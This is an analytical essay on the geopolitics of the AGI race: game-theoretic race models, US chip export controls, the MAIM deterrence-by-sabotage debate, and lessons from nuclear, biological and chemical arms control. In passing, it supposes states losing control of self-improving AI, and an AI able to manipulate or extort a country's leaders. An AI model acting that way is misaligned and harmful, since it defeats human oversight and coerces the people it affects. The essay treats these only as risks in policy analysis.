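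Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They define AGI, artificial general intelligence, as AI at least as proficient as the best humans in every cognitive domain. They start with a prisoner's dilemma, then lower the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of catastrophic risks, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because a win may not bring domination. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only in a strict sense. With those numbers, racing is never worse than restraint, and it is better if there is any chance that the rival races. They warn readers not to rely on the exact figures, and add that extinction might be far worse than a rival's victory. But the case for restraint depends heavily on whether the payoff for racing alone is 3 or 2, and nobody can measure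 it.

### What the game leaves out

The stag hunt treats each state as a single decision-maker, but real states contain many, and companies do most of the racing. It leaves out third countries, partial measures and false alarms, though a mistaken accusation would end cooperation for good under the rule above. It also assumes that both governments see the same danger. If A fears losing control and B does not, B will race, and A, expecting this, will race too.

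The most serious omission is the possibility of a decisive lead, which would end the game. The threat to resume racing deters cheating only if the other side can still carry it out later. Suppose each hidden round of racing brings a chance *w* of a decisive lead, after which the winner receives 4 in every round. The condition for restraint becomes (*d*(1 − *w*))^*k* ≥ 1/3. With four hidden rounds and high patience (*d* = 0.95), restraint fails once *w* rises above roughly 20%. If cheating takes only one round to detect but *w* is more than two thirds, restraint fails however patient the two sides are.

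The best argument against relying on an agreement is that a state could break out of it and reach superintelligence before the others responded. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in 2024 in a passage the forum post quotes. He thought this risk would make any arms control deal "extremely unstable".

Abraham, Kavner and Moon work at RAND, an American research organization with a long history in nuclear strategy. Their model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) assumes that exactly one of two countries will develop AGI. Each country chooses only between a baseline pace and a faster one with less attention to risk. When the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risk, both tend to accelerate. When the perceived risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Cooperation in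 this model means slowing the race, because neither country can call it off.

### Keeping a national lead

If a decisive lead is possible, the simplest response is to get it first. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote it, calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". Aschenbrenner gave the reason: "Superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage." An authoritarian government with such an advantage might keep it permanently, and its people could not vote that government out.

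There are also safety arguments for staying ahead. Researchers may need highly capable models to learn how to control them, so a general slowdown could also delay safety work. Whoever has a comfortable lead can also move more cautiously.

The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), a hawkish American defence think tank, adds that China trails in foundation models and the hardware to run them, so slowing everyone else down would benefit China on balance. It also argues that AI is a general-purpose capability, which negotiators cannot count and cap as they would missiles. The second objection is more troubling. An agreement that helps the country that is behind can still be worth signing for the leader if both face the same danger, but a cap that nobody can define or check is useless to both.

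The oldest formal model of this kind of race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), gives some support to both camps. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The teams' enmity *e* ranges from 0, where they do not mind who wins, to 1, where they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

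When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), capped at 1, where *n* is the number of teams. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, the risk of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces the risk to zero.

If both teams know each other's capabilities, the risk at full enmity rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a rival close behind takes fewer safety precautions. The leader's safety level in that case equals its lead divided by the enmity. A bigger lead therefore increases safety, as advocates of strength say, but so does lower enmity, and halving the enmity has the same effect as doubling the lead.

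The finding about information is awkward for anyone who wants more openness between rivals, but it applies to teams that have no agreement and respond only to how close the others are. Inspectors who confirmed that a rival had stopped would provide a different kind of information. Abraham and colleagues also criticize the model for leaving out why countries invest in the race at all.

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, takes nearly the opposite view of information in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). She argues that the greatest danger is a long period when states are unsure what their rivals can do, and that a faster, more transparent race would shorten it. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, replies there that speed is itself the problem, because companies and countries in a hurry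 neglect safety and security. Kreps has a point about uncertainty, but a government trying to win has little reason to be transparent, so it may be hard to make the race both fast and transparent.

### Would a lead be decisive?

James Fearon, a political scientist who also contributed to the collection, doubts that AGI would let one nuclear power dominate another. To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all of the other side's weapons in an operation it could never rehearse. The defender could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, use decoys, or move weapons at random. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a state from smuggling small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities. Fearon worries more that AGI would help small groups make biological and chemical weapons, a danger that the United States and China would share.

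This argument is fairly strong for invasion but weaker for slower forms of domination, such as economic dependence, and Fearon concedes having no good answer to an AI that could manipulate or extort a country's leaders. On economic domination, RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) leaves open whether an early lead would reinforce itself or fade. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes the race as a marathon rather than a sprint to a finish line, with countries competing to spread AI through their economies.

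The size of the lead also matters. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that an AI able to dominate today's systems might not dominate a rival's system that is only slightly behind it. Rivals can stay close by stealing the leader's model weights (the trained parameters), training their own models on the leader's outputs, or sabotaging its data centres. Current security would not stop a determined state from stealing the weights. An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, could still open a large gap, but it would also increase the risk that the leading country loses control of its systems, and therefore its lead.

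Governments may race anyway, since they act on what they believe. Karl Mueller of RAND argues in the same collection that a state fearing a disarming strike may attack first, even if such a strike is impossible.

### Have chip controls preserved a lead?

The United States has tried to keep its lead mainly by restricting exports of the chips used to train and run large models. It began blocking sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has changed the rules repeatedly since.

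In January 2026 the United States loosened its export controls on advanced chips. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, replaced a presumption of denial for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips with case-by-case review. President Trump had announced the change a month earlier, saying the US government would receive 25% of the revenue. But in May the Bureau confirmed that exporters still need a licence to supply Chinese-headquartered companies outside China, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

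On 16 November, Commerce tightened export controls more sharply with a 132-page rule aimed at companies that rent computing power abroad instead of importing chips. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that exporters now also need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Firms with pending or ongoing sales have 90 days to get the licences.

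Press accounts differ on which data centres the rule covers. CyberScoop describes new limits on data centres in countries under US arms embargoes. CNN, as relayed by ChinaTechNews in *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), describes limits on data centres that serve companies from those countries. CNN's version fits better with the text CyberScoop quotes, which concerns "companies headquartered in countries of concern".

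The government tightened the rule because chips were probably reaching China. Since 2024 US officials have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, over suspected diversion to China. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) also reports divisions within the administration over how to regulate overseas sales.

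It is hard to tell whether all this has preserved a lead. The United States has stayed ahead, but in 2025 Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two critics of deterrence by sabotage, put its lead over China at only months. That January the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to OpenAI's best public one. DeepSeek had trained its base model on about 2,000 Nvidia H800s, chips that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the 2022 rules. But DeepSeek's founder had said in 2024 that the chip embargo troubled the company more than a lack of money did.

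A short gap does not show whether the controls worked. It might have closed without them, but the United States also had more capital and an earlier start, which could also explain its lead. The controls seem to have delayed Chinese developers, especially by limiting how many experiments they could run and how many users they could serve. There is much less reason to think that the controls created a lead large enough to end the competition.

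Distillation makes the question harder still, because training one model on another's outputs can transfer part of an expensive capability without the chips that produced it. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). One American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

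The technique is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. If the American official is right, chip controls alone cannot preserve a lead, because competitors can copy some of the abilities of any model sold to the public. If the other two are right, Chinese companies would be close behind even without copying. Both accounts weaken the case for a strategy that depends on a large lead.

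### A lead held by democracies

Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024) proposed a version of this strategy for a group of countries, called an "entente". A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, scale up quickly, and deny its adversaries chips and the equipment to make them. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. As the coalition grew, its adversaries would have more reason to accept the same bargain and stop competing.

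The plan needs a lead that lasts long enough to make the offer. In a January 2025 essay on export controls, Amodei wrote that, because AI can help make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". He presented this as a possibility, though others have quoted the line without the hedge. Anthropic would benefit commercially from rules that hold back its Chinese competitors, which is a reason to check the argument carefully but doesn't make it wrong.

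Unlike a purely national lead, the entente gives other countries a reason to join instead of balancing against Washington, and it ends in a negotiated settlement. But the physicist Max Tegmark objected in the same month as the first essay that the coalition would be racing toward something nobody yet knows how to control, in which case the machine would win. Amodei in effect replies that authoritarian states will build it anyway and that a lead gives careful developers some room to be cautious. The strength of this reply depends on whether they would use that room. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause suggests that competition among American companies could eliminate it before any Chinese rival did.

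A coalition also has to hold together, and controls strict enough to stop diversion will sometimes apply to countries that its members would hope to recruit. Thailand, for example, is a US treaty ally and one of the five countries that now face licence requirements for advanced chips.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) rejects both a national monopoly and a simple moratorium. It argues that rivals would try to stop any state from building a system that could dominate them, and that a moratorium based on promises would leave no way to stop anyone who broke it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI.

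Under the proposed alternative, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), a state's bid for AI dominance "is met with preventive sabotage by rivals". A rival could start by covertly sabotaging a training run, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centre as a last resort. The idea is that states won't make such a bid if they expect this response.

In the game, the threat of sabotage lowers the payoff for racing alone. If rivals could ruin half of these attempts and leave the racer with nothing, an expected payoff of 4 would fall to 2, the same as when the racer fears losing control. Deterrence could therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt even for a government that does not fear losing control of its own AI. This calculation leaves out the harm escalation could cause, which is the subject of most of the criticism.

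Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, call the threat "unilateral and coercive". They add that it may not deter rivals, because a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one. They also think the threat would be useful even if it did not stop a determined rival. It would make that rival spend money on defences and push it away from the riskiest methods, above all a "recursion" in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers.

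Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that states cannot reliably see how close a rival is to superintelligence, so they might strike too early or too late. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence carries this danger, with or without MAIM. They are partly right, but MAIM depends more than most doctrines on accurate observation because it requires governments to act on what they see.

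David Abecassis, in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM*, questions whether there is a stage of progress that rivals could both detect and interrupt in time, since a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years, and that states could choose an earlier red line if necessary. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, also doubts the comparison with nuclear deterrence, which depends on reliable retaliation and on knowing who attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither, because the sabotage comes before the harm. They compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, a comparison that will not reassure anyone who shares Leo's worry about preventive attacks.

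Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise an objection that seems harder to answer. As companies improve their security, covert sabotage and cyberattacks may stop working, leaving only missiles. Missiles would also have fewer clear targets as algorithms improve and training spreads across many sites. The threat would become more dangerous and less effective. Hendrycks and Khoja do not claim that deterrence would last indefinitely. They want it to hold for some years, until states can move to a system they can verify.

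Rivals might also go beyond threats. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the contest between the United States and China as a one-round game. Cooperation in this game brings the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

### What strength and negotiation need from each other

Deterrence requires a lot of talking. A government has to tell its rivals which projects it would attack and be able to see that they are not running them. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this and include talks on red lines, transparency and verification in their proposal. They think the threat of sabotage would persuade wary states to let inspectors in.

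A negotiated limit also depends on strength. In the repeated game, each side complies only because cheating could restart the race. A state that dismantled its ability to race could not respond if the other side cheated, but one that keeps chips and researchers in reserve may look as if it is preparing to cheat. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and favours a worldwide halt, wrote that parties to a moratorium should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. Few supporters of negotiation go that far, but they all need some answer to Orsina's complaint that Leo offers no means of compulsion.

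Brundage suggests several milder measures. Countries could get access to advanced chips and cloud computing only if they accepted common safety standards and audits. If a country broke the rules, suppliers could cut off exports or switch the chips off remotely, and governments could then add tariffs or embargoes. Brundage reserves military threats for extreme cases and distinguishes them from a preemptive strike because they would follow the breach of a standard that states had already defined. The distinction matters because a government would know in advance what would provoke an attack and how to avoid one.

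The United States has not used its chips in this way. When it agreed to allow H200 sales to China, it asked for a share of the revenue but not for any limit on what Chinese companies could train, so the concession gained nothing for safety, whatever its merits as trade policy.

Other forms of strength threaten nobody. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to make the AI industry resilient enough that rivals are less tempted to attack it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war. In the stag hunt, resilience could make a state more willing to risk an agreement because it would lose less if its rival cheated. If better defences raise the payoff for restraining alone from 0 to 0.5, the confidence the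 state needs that its rival will also restrain falls from a half to a third.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) expects rivalry and coordination to remain in constant tension, and advises Washington to manage both. Both were evident on Thursday, November 19, 2026. The new chip rule took effect that day, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), and Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two leaders were warm in public, but the dispute over chips remained unresolved.

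Timing makes it harder to trade strength for limits. China is building its own chip industry, so America's control over the chip supply will probably give it less leverage each year, which is a reason to bargain soon. But a government that thinks it is about to win has reason to wait, and its rival has reason to suspect that any offer of talks is meant to gain time.

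## What do earlier agreements on dangerous technologies show?

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it proposed to give them up once an international system of control was in place. Few governments have come closer to negotiating away a lead in a dangerous technology. The proposal failed, and most later agreements have been less ambitious.

### The Baruch Plan

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, look for lessons about AI in early efforts to control atomic energy. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission. Two months later a State Department committee, whose leading consultant was the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, produced a detailed plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. The committee assumed that inspection alone would not be enough, so it proposed an international Atomic Development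 Authority that would own all uranium and run every plant with a military use. Countries would keep their power stations and civilian research. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that no single country would have them all if the authority collapsed.

The plan relied on "denaturing", or mixing another isotope into reactor fuel so that it would be hard to make into a bomb. Other scientists doubted this at once, and it never worked. The plan also relied on American and Soviet cooperation instead of immediate punishment, as Los Alamos National Laboratory notes in its history of the report.

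President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch made the proposal much tougher. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) recounts. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a rival plan five days later.

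The two plans put the steps in opposite order. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would begin by opening its territory to a survey of its atomic resources, while the United States could keep making bombs and would give them up only at the end. Under Gromyko's, states would destroy their bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect. Only the United States had any then. Two UN committees would organize the exchange of scientific information and see that states kept the agreement, but each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

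Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, saw why Moscow would object. He said the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Washington wanted it to give up both before deciding whether to go ahead with the agreement. But the Americans also had a reason to reject Gromyko's proposal that they destroy their bombs before inspections began. They relied on the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army in Europe, and without it they would have had little to bargain with if the inspectors never got in. Each government wanted the other to go first with a step that was hard to undo, since the Soviet Union could not take back the locations of its plants once it revealed them, and the United States could not quickly rebuild its arsenal.

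Smaller, matching steps might have helped, but the two sides disagreed about what each step was worth, and secrecy made this worse. In January 1946, one group of American war planners assumed that their country had 196 atomic bombs, when it had about seven.

Baruch spent much of the negotiation on the veto, which mattered less than it seemed. Critics such as the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the only real sanction would be war, which the other countries could wage without a UN vote. In the final vote in December 1946, ten countries voted in favour. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

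Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. After Hiroshima, Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb, and he did not want foreign inspectors. Forty years later Gromyko was "certain" that Stalin would never have given up the project. Many American officials were only weakly committed to the plan too, partly because they expected a long monopoly. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, usually said the Soviets would need twenty years, but they needed only four. Two of the government's senior science advisers had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within about four years, but Groves controlled the secret information and won the argument.

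This case shows that a government can badly overestimate its lead and so see a bargain as less urgent than it is. But it is only one case, and historians know far more about the American side than the Soviet one, so it can't show that international control of a powerful technology is impossible.

The American and Soviet arsenals grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. The UN dissolved its Atomic Energy Commission in 1952, and the much weaker IAEA followed in 1957. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), a blog post that draws lessons for AI, concludes that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly, and the later record mostly supports this.

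### Why states refuse inspectors

Stalin objected to inspectors partly out of a dictator's fear of outsiders, but he also had a military reason. An inspector's list of a country's bomb plants is also a list of targets. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency–security trade-off and consider it the main obstacle to arms control.

In the repeated game of the previous section, a state that intends to keep its word should welcome inspectors, because quick detection makes cooperation easier to sustain. Coe and Vaynman add the cost of being inspected. In their model, one state might arm in secret and another monitors it. Let *λ* be the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and *τ* the chance that monitors notice a round that fails. (If arming succeeds, everyone soon learns of it.) *S* is the most that the other side can offer as a reward for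 compliance, out of what both save by avoiding an arms race or a war. *G* is what a cheat gains by becoming armed instead of being caught and punished, and *c* is the cost of a round of arming. With the discount factor *d* as before, secret arming does not pay as long as

*d*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *dλG* − *c*.

Suppose *d* is 0.99, *S* is 10, *G* is 50 and *c* is 1. If a round of arming has a 10% chance of success, the monitors have to notice about 33% of failed rounds, but if the chance is 20%, they have to notice about 87%. A weapon that a state can develop quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring.

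That inequality gives the minimum level of inspection that will deter cheating. There is also a maximum level that the inspected state can safely allow. The more the inspectors see, the better placed their government is to attack or to win an arms race. Beyond some point, it would rather use this knowledge than keep the deal. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no level of inspection suits both sides, even though both would be better off with an agreement.

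Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is the clearest example. By 1996 it had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The places the inspectors most needed to see included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the security service that protected him, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown at the time. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and that belief helped bring about the 2003 invasion.

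A government doesn't need inspectors if it can count a rival's weapons from outside. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could see them. The same powers failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspections. British officials feared that inspectors would discover how low Britain's stocks of war material had fallen.

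Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, give a less favorable account of the 1922 treaty, reporting that Japanese, Italian and American ships exceeded their limits. Their most dramatic example is the battleship *Yamato*, which was 95% heavier than Japan had announced, but Japan began building it in 1937, after leaving the treaty. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* is a fairer example. It was 20% heavier than announced, and spies could not measure a ship's weight, although they could count ships well.

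Negotiators can sometimes design inspections that avoid the trade-off between verification and secrecy. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realized it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 allowed inspections at agreed sites instead. A sensor at a missile factory could show whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

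The arms races that Coe and Vaynman examine account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That is good evidence that the trade-off matters, but not that it decided the outcome each time. Stalin, for example, would probably have wanted a bomb even if inspections had carried no risk.

### Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, let five states keep nuclear weapons, while the other members promised never to acquire them. In return, the others got access to civilian nuclear technology, some assurance that their neighbours would not acquire nuclear weapons either, and a promise that the five would negotiate towards disarmament. The five gained most. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the United States and the Soviet Union used arms control more generally to contain challenges to their dominance,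 and the NPT fits that description well.

IAEA inspectors audit each country's nuclear material and visit the plants that handle it. States have mostly tolerated this because such plants are large, few and usually separate from other military secrets. A workshop that turns the material into a bomb is small, easy to disguise and likely to be on a military base. According to Coe and Vaynman, this difference helps explain why the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but not of military bases.

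Iraq hid a weapons programme from the IAEA in the 1980s while it was a member of the NPT. The agency responded by seeking wider powers, which many states have since accepted. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Still, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. The treaty deserves some of the credit, along with American security guarantees and pressure from both superpowers.

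The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned an entire class of weapons but provided for no inspectors. The United States gave up little by signing, since President Nixon had already ended its offensive programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed and then secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an organization that posed as a civilian drug developer. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who moved to the United States, said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. Without inspectors, the United States had no way to prove that it was complying.

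Governments later spent six years negotiating an inspection system for the convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats but would put biodefence and commercial secrets at risk. A laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons, so inspectors would have to examine much legitimate work closely.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has inspectors who also visit private factories. The chemical industry helped design the inspection system, which lets companies cover equipment or withhold files unrelated to weapons. In 2023 the inspectors confirmed that the United States had destroyed the last of the more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons that members had declared. Most armies had come to see these weapons as a burden, so giving them up was a smaller sacrifice than the tonnage suggests.

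The Chemical Weapons Convention has worked less well against undeclared weapons than declared ones. Syria joined in 2013, but investigators found that its government used sarin again in 2017. Members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021. Any member may demand a surprise inspection of another, but none had done so through 2025.

### The Montreal Protocol and New START

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 at first required members to halve their use of the main chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Governments then tightened the limits repeatedly, and the world has now phased out 98% of these substances, according to Earth.Org's *Lessons for COP30*. Almost everyone gained from a thicker ozone layer, and the few large producers could sell substitutes. Members also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and they paid poorer members to make the change.

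Compliance was easier to check than with weapons, because scientists can measure the banned gases in the air. In 2018 they detected an unexpected rise in emissions of one of these gases without having to inspect any factories. They needed years to trace much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. Each side could inspect the other up to 18 times a year, and they exchanged detailed data. Inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed, and President Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023, a year into the full-scale war in Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor.

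The treaty's procedures had worked for a decade, but they broke down when relations between the United States and Russia collapsed. The treaty also left out short-range nuclear weapons and some of Russia's newer systems. According to *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, a paper from the Washington defence think tank CSBA, some experts had wanted to use the 2021 extension as leverage for talks on these weapons. The Biden administration extended the treaty for the full five years without conditions.

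### Do treaties change what states do?

A few famous cases could easily be misleading. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman et al., 2022) reviews the evidence on treaties in general. According to Steven Hoffman in Democracy Without Borders, his team searched 11 databases, screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties. They then combined the results of the 82 better studies.

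Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that seemed able to make other kinds of treaty more effective. The researchers combined studies of far fewer than the 250,000 agreements that *Lessons for COP30* says they analyzed. That figure is roughly the number of treaties in existence.

The finding is discouraging, though it applies only loosely to arms control. Statistical studies work best when many countries have joined a treaty and many have not, and a treaty between two nuclear powers allows no such comparison. A correlation also cannot prove that enforcement caused the better results, because governments may accept strict enforcement mainly where they already intend to comply.

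Downs and colleagues explain that this selection problem matters because governments choose treaties they expect to keep, so high compliance may mean only that a treaty requires little more than its members would have done anyway. They were answering scholars who had concluded that enforcement was unnecessary because states usually keep their treaties without any threat of punishment. They compare this reasoning to judging school orchestras by their wrong notes. An orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals may make no more mistakes than before, because it now plays easier pieces.

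Agreements that demand more are more tempting to break, so they need stronger punishment to hold. In one model, two countries each start with a 100% tariff. A deal to cut tariffs by 5% holds if a country that cheats faces two rounds of retaliation, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s fit this account. SALT II let both sides increase their nuclear weapons by 50% to 70%, close to what they already planned. Downs and colleagues suspect that the Montreal Protocol was shallow too, since much of the early reduction in emissions came before ratification. This criticism seems fair for the first targets but is much less convincing for the near-total phase-out that followed. Downs and colleagues also concede that the INF Treaty and the deep nuclear cuts of 1991 had little formal enforcement, but note that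 the Soviet system was then falling apart.

Shallow agreements may still be useful if they lead to deeper ones. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, says the SALT treaties "paved the way" for later reductions. Negotiators gained experience and learned to count missiles by satellite. But the large cuts came only after Mikhail Gorbachev changed Soviet policy, so SALT's contribution is hard to separate from his.

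Critics of arms control worry that governments will protect a treaty at the expense of its purpose. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington is "loath to call out" violations and keeps complying long after its opponents have stopped. The history of the INF Treaty partly supports this criticism. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty, but it did not withdraw until 2019. The same evidence also supports a treaty whose members agree in advance how they will respond to a violation.

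### How AI compares

No earlier technology combines all the features that make AI hard to control. The table compares frontier AI with each case.

| Agreement | Similar to AI | Different from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | A leader unsure of its lead; great promise and great danger | Governments owned the technology, and it had little civilian use yet |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | A scarce physical input: enriched uranium then, advanced chips now | Nobody can copy uranium |
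| Biological Weapons Convention | Civilian and military work look alike | Armies doubted that the weapons were useful |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Private companies with trade secrets | The banned weapons had little military or civilian value |
| Montreal Protocol | A few large companies made most of the product | Substitutes existed, and scientists could detect cheating in the air |
| New START | Two rival powers with most of the capability | Missiles are countable and change slowly |

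Private ownership may be less of an obstacle to an agreement on AI than it first appears. Chemical companies accepted inspectors, and the makers of ozone-destroying gases came to support a ban. But these companies expected to keep selling other products, while a limit on frontier models would restrict what AI companies most want to sell.

Copying is a harder problem because a thief can copy a trained model in hours, and no inspector could be sure of recovering every copy. An agreement would therefore do better to limit the training of dangerous models than to collect them afterwards. Whether anyone could check compliance depends on how well chips and data centres can be monitored. The faster a cheat can succeed, the closer the monitoring has to be, which adds to the difficulty.

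Zaidi and Dafoe point to another difference. Once a country can be sure of retaliating after a nuclear attack, extra warheads add little, so rivals can agree on a limit. AI has no obvious level at which more capability stops being useful. They also note that the world had seen Hiroshima before it debated control of the bomb, and that future technologies may not give governments such a visible warning before they have to decide.

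AI's civilian value is probably the greatest obstacle to an agreement limiting it. Coe and Vaynman observe that governments between the wars could have made armies easier to limit by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Spies could have checked such a ban, but the economic cost would have been enormous. A ban on all advanced AI would also be easier to check, at an enormous economic cost. A ban on only the most dangerous systems would cost far less, but inspectors would have to distinguish those systems from the ones companies could still build.

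## What have governments agreed through summits, treaties and the United Nations?

No international agreement yet separates dangerous AI systems from permitted ones. Governments have endorsed many texts on civilian AI since 2019, but nearly all are political declarations or statements of principle, and the only treaty on how AI may be used has not entered into force. The texts with the most signatories generally contain the weakest commitments.

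### The first principles

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental principles on AI in May 2019. Forty-two governments joined, including the United States during Trump's first term. Under the principles, which are not legally binding, AI should be safe and respect human rights, and developers should give people enough information to challenge its results. A month later the G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's.

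The OECD's most lasting contribution may be its definition of an AI system. The European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI treaty both use nearly the same wording, so lawmakers are regulating the same thing even when they disagree about the rules.

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, followed in 2021 with a recommendation on the ethics of AI. All UNESCO members adopted it, though the United States was not a member then. The recommendation opposes the use of AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. A government can easily accept a broad principle like this if nobody will ask how it applies at home. China, for example, adopted the recommendation, and its police went on using AI to watch the public on a very large scale.

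In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, wrote a voluntary code of conduct for developers of the most advanced AI systems as part of its Hiroshima AI Process. The G7 asks these developers to test their models, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. In February 2025 the OECD opened a scheme for companies to describe how they follow the code, and 20 organizations reported in the first round. The OECD publishes their answers but does not audit them.

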